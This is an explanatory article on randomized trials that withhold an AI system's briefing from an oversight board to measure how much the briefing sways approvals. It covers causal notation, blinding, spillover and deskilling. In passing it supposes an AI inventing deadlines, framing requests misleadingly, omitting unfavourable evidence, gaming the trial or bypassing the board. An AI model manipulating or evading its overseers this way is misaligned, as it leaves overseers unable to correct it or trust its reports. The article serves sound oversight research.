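# Withholding the AI's briefing from randomly chosen oversight decisions as a control condition

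## Why some overseers would be asked to decide without the AI's briefing

In human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an overseer is a person or panel with authority to approve, refuse, correct or stop what the system does. The overseer often learns about a case from the system itself, through a briefing, which may be a recommendation, arguments, a summary or a selection of evidence. To find out how far the briefing steers overseers, an experiment can withhold it from randomly chosen decisions, which form the control arm, and provide it for the rest, which form the briefed arm. Because decisions are assigned to the arms at random, a difference between the decisions in the two arms that is too large for chance to explain is an effect of the briefing.

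Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They argue that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. They warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do so. A power to countermand the AI, by overruling or stopping an action that it proposes or has begun, provides the control, but the understanding may come from the AI's briefing. A year without a single countermand is then consistent with an AI that behaved well or one that argued well, so a test is needed to tell which.

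Oversight can go wrong even when nothing in the AI's account is meant to persuade. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often leave a trace of their reasoning and actions for a person to check. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who worked from such a trace missed small but important errors. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

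A company might have an AI system that does office and programming work under limited permissions. When a task requires more, such as access to a customer database or the right to make payments without sign-off, the system sends a request and a briefing to a review board, which approves or refuses the request. The board might approve 60% of requests when it sees the briefing and 50% when the briefing is withheld.

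### Informing and manipulating

A briefing can change the board's vote for good or bad reasons. The board might refuse access to the customer database until it learns from the briefing that the task needs only two columns, neither of them sensitive. It might also approve access because the AI stressed a deadline that does not exist. In both cases a refusal becomes an approval, so the vote count alone does not distinguish them.

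The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the other person free to deliberate. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens that person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more emphasis on awareness, defining manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It also notes that manipulation could help AI systems evade oversight.

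Neither line is easy to apply. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that many researchers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. It also objects to the test of bypassed reason, because people often rely sensibly on mental shortcuts, and triggering one need not be manipulative. Usage also varies by field. In law, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), manipulation may mean inducing someone to do something they did not originally intend. That definition would cover the honest note about the two columns.

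Influence is a broader notion that avoids the dispute. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen says that an AI influences people when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This definition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which an experiment can estimate. The 10-point gap between the board's two approval rates does not by itself show whether the influence was also manipulation.

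### Evidence that AI can persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first two experiments, AI persuaders moved attitudes about 14 points further than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and were paid for hours of preparation, moved them 8.3 points, and professional canvassers in the third experiment moved them 6.9. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat,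 the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers by about 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited it to a human's message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect across the human and AI groups (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This is a problem for a review board, because a conscientious briefing would also be long and full of specific claims.

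Other work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also supported the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Gausen describes randomized trials with nearly 100,000 people in total. A persuasion study with 77,000 of them found effects of 12 to 16 percentage points for the most capable ("frontier") models, and further training brought small open models up to the same level. In another study, 16,000 people played games that gave them an incentive to withhold information from any partner that was an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at extracting that information.

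The effect depends on the setting, though. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. About a third read static cards instead of interacting with the AI. On public policy, the AI changed beliefs more often than the cards did. On health, an AI with a goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. Explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics raised the share of AI messages containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change participants' beliefs any further. Checking briefings for signs of manipulation therefore may not reveal whether they changed anyone's beliefs.

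No participant in these studies was an overseer. They were paid online volunteers, and the AI had been told to persuade them. A review board knows more about its subject and knows who wrote the briefing. Knowledge seems to protect people only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Time reduces the effect a good deal more. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a board may vote an hour after it reads the briefing, and any permission it grants stays in force after the effect has faded. The studies make it plausible that a briefing could move a board, but they don't measure how far it would move this one.

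### Why asking the overseers does not settle it

The cheapest check would be to ask board members whether the briefing swayed them. Their answers could mislead in more than one direction.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate Amazon products before and after reading an AI summary of customer reviews. On a five-point scale, attitudes moved an average of 0.64 points toward the summary, and the shift was larger when people read the summary before the reviews. Yet participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even where the summary had moved them more. This is only suggestive evidence that people underestimate the AI's influence, because helpfulness is an indirect measure of how influenced they felt. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 86.8% of participants who took financial advice from a manipulative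 AI agent found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral agent. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had prompted them to look for one.

People who notice the influence can also be swayed by it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI arguments that drew on participants' personal information, participants reported feeling more influenced, and their rankings of the options still moved. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), one of the defences tested against manipulative AI prompts made people comply less often but did not measurably raise their reported awareness. A board member may sincerely report having seen through the briefing and discounted it, yet still have voted differently because of it.

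### Why a comparison of periods does not settle it

Comparing approval rates from before and after the AI began writing briefings can't isolate the briefings' effect, because the mix of requests may also have changed. Suppose the board approves 70% of narrow requests and 30% of broad ones, with or without a briefing. If narrow requests rise from half of the total in the last year without briefings to three quarters in the first year with them, the overall approval rate rises from 50% to 60%, even though the briefings had no effect.

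An analyst who knows which requests were narrow can correct for that, but other things also change from one year to the next. Board members gain experience, management becomes more or less willing to take risks, and a newer model replaces the old one and files better requests. Some of these changes leave no record, so the analyst can't correct for them. Comparing members who opened the briefing with members who skipped it has a similar problem, since a member may open the briefing because the request looks doubtful.

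### Potential decisions and random assignment

Statisticians describe what is missing in these comparisons with potential outcomes: for each case, the result under each condition that might have applied. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies the idea to judges who decide cases with or without a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm in use before trial. Its notation carries over to the review board. For any one request, D(1) is the decision the board would make with the briefing and D(0) the decision it would make without. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The effect of the briefing on that request is

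D(1) − D(0),

which equals 1 if the briefing turns a refusal into an approval, −1 if it turns an approval into a refusal, and 0 if it changes nothing.

A board decides each request either with the briefing, which gives D(1), or without it, which gives D(0), so nobody observes both decisions. Having the board vote twice doesn't fully solve this, because members who have already voted may stick to their vote whatever they read next. The briefing's effect on a single request therefore can't be measured, but its average effect over many requests can.

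Let a coin toss decide, for each request, whether the board gets the briefing. The coin takes no account of how broad the request is, how busy the board is or how the newest model writes. The requests in the two arms will then be alike on average in all these respects, including the ones nobody recorded. They will also be alike in the share that the board would approve without a briefing. The control arm's 50% is thus an estimate of what the board would have done with the briefed arm's requests had it never seen the briefings. Apart from chance error,

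average of D(1) − D(0) = approval rate in the briefed arm − approval rate in the control arm = 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points.

This average is the decision effect, the change that the briefing causes in overseers' decisions. It is a net figure, so refusals caused by the briefing offset some of the approvals it caused. The AI can still write briefings for the control arm, provided the experimenters store them where the board never sees them (sealed briefings).

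Besides random assignment, the calculation requires that a briefing on one case not affect decisions in other cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the Public Safety Assessment, also has to make this assumption. A board member who remembers Monday's briefing while deciding Tuesday's unbriefed request violates it.

### Where the evidence comes from

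*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a small experiment that used this method with people judging AI output. Participants judged eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and four of the answers were wrong. Those who saw only the answer accepted it 57.3% of the time, while others who also saw an explanation arguing that it was right accepted it 66.0% of the time. The researchers call such explanations persuasive but not informative, but their figures are less clear-cut, because overall accuracy also rose, from 53.8% to 58.3%. With 25 people in each group, neither difference is strong evidence, and every participant still saw the AI's answer.

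Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a task closer to the review board's. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study compared three permission systems and withheld no briefing. Its prompts described each action without recommending approval. Even so, in the group that set standing rules in advance, 148 of the excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them after a person had approved them. An unbriefed board may likewise approve requests that it should refuse, so its 50% is a baseline for comparison and doesn't show what the right rate would be.

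As of October 2026, there is no known published trial in which experimenters withheld a frontier AI system's briefing from its overseers. Most of the evidence comes from trials of algorithmic advice given to people in other fields, such as judges, child-protection workers and software developers. These trials are only loosely comparable to the review board's situation. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, gives a judge a recommendation about someone else, whereas the board's AI system writes the case for its own request.

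## How the comparison is set up: what is withheld, from whom and when

The Public Safety Assessment trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, assigned cases between the middle of 2017 and the end of 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the court clerk's staff calculated risk scores for every case. In even-numbered cases, they gave the judge a printout of the scores, a recommendation on bail, and the criminal history and age data behind them. In odd-numbered cases, the judge got no printout. The review board could follow the same outline, but its AI system, unlike a risk formula, could react to the experiment, so several steps need more protection.

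### From request to outcome

Before the trial starts, the experimenters write down which requests are eligible. They might include every request for data access or spending rights but exclude emergencies, where a slower decision could do harm. The results then apply only to eligible requests. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a Utah trial of the same assessment that excluded arrested people whose records from other states the software could not read, so its findings may not hold for them.

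The person who decides whether a request is eligible must not know which arm it will join. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials in medicine, requires the same of staff who accept or reject patients. Suppose each arm has 100 requests, and the board approves 60 with the briefing and 50 without. A secretary who has seen the random assignments reclassifies ten weak control-arm requests as emergencies, which removes them from the comparison. The board would have refused all ten, so the control arm's approval rate rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 4.

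For every eligible request, the AI writes the briefing it would write in normal work. The experimenters seal the briefing by storing it with the request and the case file, where neither the AI nor the board can open or alter it. A random draw assigns the request to an arm only after the briefing is sealed. In the briefed arm, the secretary releases the briefing. In the control arm, the briefing stays sealed, and the board gets the request and whatever records the protocol allows. Deadlines and access to staff are the same in both arms.

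After the board votes, and before members learn anything more about the case, the secretary records the vote, any conditions and how long the decision took. If a member never opens a released briefing, the request still counts in the briefed arm, because dropping it would bring back the self-selection that the random draw removed.

Finally, the experimenters follow every request for a fixed period. In Dane County, the plan was to follow each case for two years after randomization. For the board, 90 days might be enough. Auditors would record any misuse of approved access and any task that failed or ran late after a refusal. The experimenters use these records to estimate the outcome effect, which is how much the briefing changes how well things turn out. The records are less complete than the votes, because nobody learns what the AI would have done with access that the board refused.

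### Why the draw comes after the briefing

An AI that knew the arm in advance could adapt to it. For a control-arm request, it could move its arguments from the withheld briefing to the request form, which the board still reads. For a briefed request, it could write with unusual restraint because the experimenters are watching. Either change would probably shrink the measured gap. If the experimenters draw the arm only after the AI has finished writing, it can't tailor its writing to the arm. An AI that knows about the trial could still write restrained briefings throughout, so the experimenters should also compare the trial's briefings with older ones.

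The draw has to be unpredictable. Under the CONSORT guide, hospital numbers, dates of birth and simple alternation do not count as random, because staff can foresee the next assignment. Dane County's use of odd and even digits has the same weakness, although only one clerk knew the pending case numbers, so prosecutors could not manipulate them, and the two groups were similar in background. An AI that files hundreds of requests might work out such a rule from the board's replies, so a random number from a service outside the AI's reach is safer. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial of software that marks suspected polyps during colonoscopy, used a central online service for its draw. This took place within 24 hours before the procedure, after staff had confirmed eligibility.

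With sealed briefings, the experimenters also know what the AI would have said in the control arm. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) describe a tool that records advice without showing it as "silently deployed". In the Dane County data from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75.5% of cases where the judge had seen it and 69.9% of control cases, where the judge had not. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), a weaker influence than the 75.5% alone might suggest. In Utah, Imai and colleagues report that judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of control cases and 46.1% of cases where they had the assessment.

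The stored recommendations also let the researchers in Dane County calculate limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone, even though no judge there handed decisions over to it. The review board's experimenters could use sealed briefings to study particular kinds of argument. For example, they could estimate the decision effect for only the requests whose briefings stress a deadline. Those requests are comparable across the arms because the AI wrote every briefing before the draw. Without sealed briefings, the experimenters could not tell which control-arm requests to use.

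### How much to withhold

"Withholding the briefing" can mean several things. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 80 papers and sorts the help an AI gives into its predictions, information about those predictions, information about the model, and features of the surrounding system, such as workflow. Some of the studies hid the prediction but showed other material, in one case to leave people as much control over the decision as possible. The review board can choose among four depths of withholding.

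| What the control arm goes without | What the board still gets from the AI | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation only | Arguments, summary and selected evidence | The board can usually infer the recommendation from the arguments |
| The whole argued briefing | Documents and logs that the AI picked out | The AI's choice of what to include, what to omit and what to put first |
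| The briefing and the selected evidence | The request form and any case file that the AI maintains | The wording and scope of the request, and the framing of the file |
| All material that the AI produced | Nothing directly, since staff compile the file from original records | Which requests the AI made and when, and any changes it made to the underlying records |

Removing only the recommendation is a weak test because the rest of the AI's advice may still influence the decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which critical care physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment options for each patient. They were randomly assigned to see one recommended treatment, options to consider or options to avoid. Physicians who saw only options to avoid had no recommendation to follow, but the researchers expected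 the warnings to make them reconsider plans that the AI had labelled high-risk.

If only the AI's argument is withheld, the AI can still influence the board through its choice of evidence. For example, it might attach three logs showing that earlier access caused no trouble and leave out a fourth that shows a leak. Every document would be accurate and none would argue for approval, but the board would have a one-sided picture. In Dane County, withholding the printout also withheld selected evidence, because the printout included criminal history. Prosecutors sometimes told the judge about that history anyway, and Utah judges could search for it online. Control-arm overseers who find the facts independently do not invalidate the comparison, because unaided overseers would ordinarily do the same.

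Withholding more of the briefing removes more of the AI's influence, but it also removes facts. If the control-arm board never hears that a task needs only two harmless columns of a database, the gap between the arms combines the effect of knowing this with the effect of the AI's arguments. A third arm, in which the board sees the AI's evidence but no recommendation or argument, can help separate the two effects. Suppose the board approves 60% of requests with the full briefing, 56% with the evidence alone, and 50% with neither. The evidence then adds 6 points, and the recommendation and argument add 4 more once the board has the evidence. A third arm leaves fewer requests in each, so the estimates are less precise.

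### Influence common to both arms

At every depth except the last, both arms include the AI's wording of the request. The AI might describe access to an entire customer database as "read-only reporting access". Suppose the board approves 50% of such requests without a briefing and 60% with one, but would have approved only 35% if a member of staff had described them neutrally. The AI has then raised approvals by 25 percentage points, but the trial detects only the 10 points added by the briefing.

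The notation for potential decisions can show what is missing. Let D(1, a) be the decision with a briefing and the AI's own case file, D(0, a) the decision with that file but no briefing, and D(0, n) the decision with a neutral file and no briefing. Then

D(1, a) − D(0, n) = [D(1, a) − D(0, a)] + [D(0, a) − D(0, n)].

The trial estimates the average of the first bracket but provides no information about the second, because neither arm uses a neutral file. The bail trials largely avoided this problem because a police officer wrote the affidavit that the judge read in every case. To measure the second bracket, the experimenters would need another arm in which staff write the file from original records.

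The AI may also influence which cases reach the board. It might request access only where approval is likely and find ways around the board for everything else. Both arms would then consist of easy requests, and a small decision effect would be weak evidence about the hard ones. Randomizing requests can't reveal this selection, so auditors would have to check a sample of the actions that the AI took without asking.

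### Which unit to randomize

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice in papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Researchers randomized decision-makers in 69.0% of the trials, individual decisions in 19.0% and groups of decision-makers in 4.0%. About three quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written scenarios, so these shares are a poor guide to what suits a working board.

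When the draw assigns each decision separately, the same members decide both with and without briefings. A strict member is strict in both arms, so differences between members largely cancel out. A few members can also supply hundreds of decisions. The main weakness is that members may carry what they learned from earlier briefings into control-arm decisions.

The unit of assignment can also be larger than one decision. In Utah, a defendant who was arrested again stayed in the same arm. The board could likewise assign each project as a whole to one arm, so that it never reads a briefing on a project's first request and then decides the next request without one.

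Randomizing overseers keeps those in the control arm away from briefings for the whole trial. It also shows how decisions would differ if every case had a briefing or none did. But it requires many overseers. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, trials that randomized decision-makers had a median of about 100 decision-makers, compared with about 28 in trials that randomized decisions. If a company has only eight reviewers, one unusually lenient person can shift an arm's approval rate, and repeated decisions by one reviewer add less information than decisions by different reviewers. Because each overseer stays in one arm, random assignment also has to happen before most of the briefings, so the experimenters must hide from the AI which overseer will decide each case.

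If overseers deliberate together, a briefed member may repeat the AI's arguments to an unbriefed one. Randomizing whole panels prevents this within a panel, though members of different panels may still talk to each other. Randomizing by panel leaves even fewer units to compare, and a company with a single review board can't do it.

Randomizing days or weeks is easy to administer, because nobody gets a briefing during a control period. But workloads change over time, and with few periods one unusual week can distort the result. An AI with access to the schedule could also hold a doubtful request until a day when briefings are provided. To prevent this, the experimenters can close the day's queue and seal its briefings before randomly deciding whether to withhold them. Randomizing by project seems the best starting point for a company with one board, and randomizing by day is an alternative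 if members can't keep projects mentally separate.

### Balancing stakes and fixing the plan

High-stakes requests are usually rare, so a random draw can split them unevenly between the arms. If a coin toss assigns each of 40 such requests to an arm, the split will be 25 to 15 or more uneven about 15% of the time. Stratified randomization avoids this by drawing separately for high-stakes and low-stakes requests. Someone other than the AI should classify the stakes before the draw.

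Stratification also needs blocks, for example two briefed and two control requests in every four. But a secretary who knows the block size and has seen two briefed requests at the start of a block can tell that the next two will be controls. To make the sequence less predictable, the CONSORT guide suggests larger blocks or randomly varying sizes, and cites a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the assignment. The colonoscopy trial with the central online service varied its block size among 4, 6 and 8.

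A company may want to withhold fewer briefings when the stakes are high, and the analysis then has to account for this. Suppose the board approves 70% of 300 low-stakes requests and 30% of 100 high-stakes ones, with or without a briefing. The company withholds half of the low-stakes briefings but only a tenth of the high-stakes ones. The control arm has 108 approvals among 160 requests (67.5%), and the briefed arm has 132 among 240 (55%). A simple comparison would show a 12.5-point effect that does not exist. The analyst should compare the arms separately for low-stakes and high-stakes requests, then take a weighted average of the two differences.

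The experimenters should fix the main measure, the method of analysis and the stopping point before the first draw. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, checking the results in five interim analyses at the usual 5% threshold raises the risk of a false positive to about 19%. The guide also cites evidence that published outcomes often differ from those originally planned, frequently in favour of statistically significant results.

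The company should also commit in advance to how it will respond to the result. Otherwise, managers who like fast approvals could explain away any result, by saying that a large effect shows the briefings are helpful and a small one proves the board is independent. The company might agree to keep the current process if the decision effect is clearly below 3 points. If the effect is clearly above 3 points, outside reviewers would check a sample of briefings for accuracy before the board used any more of them for high-stakes requests. If the estimate is too uncertain to show which side of 3 points the effect is on, the trial would continue for a set number of decisions.

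### Who can know the arm

Experimenters can always conceal an assignment until the draw, but they can't always blind people, that is, keep them from learning the assignment afterwards. In the bail trials, arrested people did not know whether the judge had the assessment. This supports the assumption that the assessment affects their behaviour only through the judge's decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* points out that the assumption fails if the judge tells the arrested person about the recommendation and this changes the person's behaviour.

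For the review board, the AI is in the position of the arrested person. If it learns that the board approved its request without a briefing, it might use the access more cautiously or file the next request differently. The board's reply and the reasons given with it should therefore not reveal which arm the request was in. Staff who are waiting for the task don't need to know the arm either.

Auditors who judge the outcomes can work from logs that don't show which arm each decision was in. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a similar arrangement, in which endoscopists, patients and recruitment staff knew whether the polyp-detection software was in use but the histopathologists did not. The board's analyst can analyse the arms labelled only as A and B.

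The overseer is harder to blind, because the briefing is visibly missing. Board members may try harder when they know the experimenters are watching how they manage alone. Suppose an unbriefed board would approve 55% of requests in ordinary work, but checks more carefully in the control arm and approves 50%. If the briefed arm approves 60%, the measured effect is 10 points, but the difference from ordinary unbriefed work is only 5. Members might also resent the extra work and take less care. It should help a little to tell them that the draw is random, so that they don't take a missing briefing as a warning, and to record both arms in the same way.

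In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), He, Kwan and colleagues gave ten cardiologists 3,495 heart ultrasound studies, each with an initial measurement by either an AI or a sonographer (a specialist who performs ultrasound scans), without telling them which. To keep the sources indistinguishable, the researchers had the AI annotate only one heartbeat, although it could annotate all of them. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32.3% of the studies and incorrectly for 24.2%, and were unsure about the rest. They substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

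The review board's experimenters could similarly have staff write a briefing for each control-arm request, in the same format as the AI's. This would show whether the AI influences the board more than a colleague does, but not how the board would decide with no briefing. Disguising the source may also weaken the AI's influence. A long briefing full of specific claims would be easy to recognize as the AI's, so the experimenters might have to limit its length. Similar limits removed the AI's advantage in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

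## Keeping the control arm free of AI influence

AI can still influence the board's decision on a request when the briefing is sealed. Members may remember earlier briefings, hear about the sealed one from a colleague, put the request aside until they can have a briefing, or ask another AI system what to do. The control arm then no longer shows what the board would decide without AI, and the measured difference between the arms may be too small or too large.

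### Earlier briefings

Spillover occurs when the briefing for one decision influences another decision, either through the same overseer's memory or through colleagues. Wang and Baiocchi analyse the first kind. A person may respond differently to the hundredth piece of advice than to the first, and long use of an algorithm may also change how they decide without it. A potential decision therefore depends on past briefings as well as the present one.

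Wang and Baiocchi define four average effects on outcomes, and the same definitions work for decisions. In a simplified version of their notation, D(h, z) is the board's decision on a request, where h is 1 if the board had a briefing for every earlier request and 0 if it never had one, and z is 1 if it has a briefing for this request and 0 if not. Suppose a board that has never had a briefing approves 50% of requests, and a board reading its first briefing approves 58%. A board that has always had briefings approves 62% when it has one and 55% when the briefing is withheld.

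| Effect | Average of | Comparison | Board's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | D(1, 1) − D(0, 0) | Briefings on every request, against none at all | 62 − 50 = 12 points |
| Immediate | D(0, 1) − D(0, 0) | A first briefing, against still having none | 58 − 50 = 8 points |
| Habituation | D(1, 1) − D(0, 1) | A briefing after long use, against a first briefing | 62 − 58 = 4 points |
| Skilling | D(1, 0) − D(0, 0) | No briefing after long use, against never having had one | 55 − 50 = 5 points |

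The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 8 + 4 = 12, because D(0, 1) cancels when they are added. The two effects can have opposite signs. For example, briefings might confuse members at first but help them later, in which case training before the trial would be sensible.

Now suppose a coin toss decides, for each request, whether the same members get a briefing. After a few weeks, every control decision comes from people who have read many briefings. If reading half of the briefings changes members as much as reading all of them would, the board approves 62% of requests with a briefing and 55% without one. Briefings have raised approvals by 12 points, but 5 of those points are also present in the control decisions, so the trial measures only 7. In general, a trial like this measures the global effect (here 12 points) minus the skilling effect (5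 points). The 7-point difference is accurate for what happens when a board used to briefings goes without one, but it understates how far briefings have moved the board from where it began.

Despite its name, the skilling effect covers any after-effect of past advice. Members may have learned from honest briefings which database columns are harmless, or they may still feel hurried by deadlines the AI invented. Either would raise approvals in the control arm.

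Randomizing decision by decision can mislead even when nothing persists into the control arm, because the briefed arm has then had fewer briefings than it would have in full use. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the estimate of the global effect is biased whenever outcomes steadily rise or steadily fall with the number of past exposures. In one of their models, people agree with an algorithm more and more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the bias in the estimated effect on accuracy approaches

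−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where p is the share of decisions made with advice, μ is the share of recommendations that are correct, and β is the extra agreement that comes with full habituation. The middle factor appears because each additional agreement replaces a wrong decision with probability μ and a right one with probability 1 − μ. With advice on half of the decisions, an algorithm that is right 80% of the time, and 20 points of extra agreement, the trial understates the gain in accuracy by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 points.

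The direction of the bias depends on how people adapt. In a second model, people see the algorithm make mistakes and gradually start to ignore it, so the trial overstates the benefit by 1.2 points with the same numbers. In a third, they learn when to trust it, and the trial understates the benefit by 10 points. A company that doesn't know how its board adapts can't correct the estimate by reasoning alone.

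### Separating the effects

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which randomly assigns each overseer to always get the advice, never get it, gain it at a set period, or lose it at a set period. With five periods, the switch can happen at the start of period 2, 3, 4 or 5.

In period 3, for example, the analyst estimates the global effect by comparing overseers who have had briefings throughout with those who have had none so far. The immediate effect is the difference between overseers who get their first briefing in period 3 and those who have had none so far. The habituation effect is the difference between overseers who have had briefings throughout and those who get their first in period 3. The skilling effect is the difference between overseers who have just lost their briefings and those who have never had any. Overseers who will gain or lose briefings later count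 in these comparisons until they switch.

The design also helps explain why the effect changes over time. If the global effect grows from 8 points in the first month to 12 in the sixth, overseers may have come to rely on the briefings, or the requests may have changed so that any briefing now makes more difference. Data from overseers who read their first briefing in the sixth month can separate these explanations. If their decisions also shift by 12 points, growing reliance on the briefings is not the cause.

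With five periods, the stepped design needs at least ten overseers or separate panels, one for each schedule, and estimates would be very noisy with a single overseer on each. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing agreement, the stepped design estimated the global effect more accurately than decision-level randomization only above about 175 decision-makers when past exposure mattered strongly, and only above about 3,700 when it mattered a quarter as much. Below those numbers, its extra noise added more error than the removed bias would have. But decision-level randomization still gives no direct estimate of the immediate, habituation and skilling effects.

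A company with one board can't run the stepped design, but it can look for short-lived spillover in an ordinary trial. The draw makes it random whether a control decision follows a briefed decision or another control decision. If the board approves control requests more often after a briefed decision, the earlier briefing has probably carried over. Wang and Baiocchi note that the 2020 analysis of the Dane County trial tested for spillover between decisions and found none, though the test may have had too little statistical power to detect it. A company's test would also miss slow changes in its board, because the members have much the same long history of briefings in both groups of control decisions.

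A pause between briefed and control periods would let some influence fade, but nobody knows how long it should last. The attitude changes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after five to ten months, but that doesn't show that a weekend would be long enough. The company can get the cleanest control group before it introduces briefings, by randomly choosing some overseers who won't start receiving them.

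Few researchers have dealt with the problem. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 of 274 trials (18.6%) assessed whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lingered after the advice stopped, although every trial exposed at least one person repeatedly. The count is approximate because an AI tool made the first classification and one researcher checked it, changing 36 of the entries on this point. Their framework also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, though they acknowledge that large language models can adapt to their users. If the AI learned during the trial which arguments work on this board, the treatment itself would change, and the analyst could mistake the AI's improvement for the board's habituation.

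### Loss of skill

Skill loss would distort the outcome effect in the opposite direction from lingering persuasion. Suppose members who have never had briefings judge 70% of requests correctly, members with briefings judge 76% correctly, and members who are used to briefings judge only 64% correctly without them. A trial that uses the same members in both arms would show a 12-point gain in accuracy from the briefings, twice the true gain of 6. The company might then keep the briefings because its board has become worse without them.

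The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI detection software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

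That comparison of two periods was not randomized, although the centres were taking part in a randomized trial of the software. According to a reaction from the Science Media Centre (2025), the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. As Zhou notes, the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which also affects detection. The mix of men and women is a less likely explanation, because the later group had proportionally more men, who have adenomas more often, and that should have raised the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

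A newer Norwegian study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used detection software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors the rates were 31.9% and 36.3%, and after adjustment for differences between patients this change was also consistent with chance. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so this study was not randomized either. It also doesn't rule out skill loss, because the lower end of the confidence interval for experienced doctors is a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

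Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did randomize access to AI in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then lost access without warning for three more. They got 57% of the last three right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants in the AI group could reach that threshold by copying answers. A second experiment excluded people based on an unaided pretest instead, and the gap among the 585 remaining participants was smaller (71% against 77%) but still statistically significant. People who said they had asked the AI mainly for answers did worst, at 65%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this result doesn't show that asking for answers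 caused the lower score.

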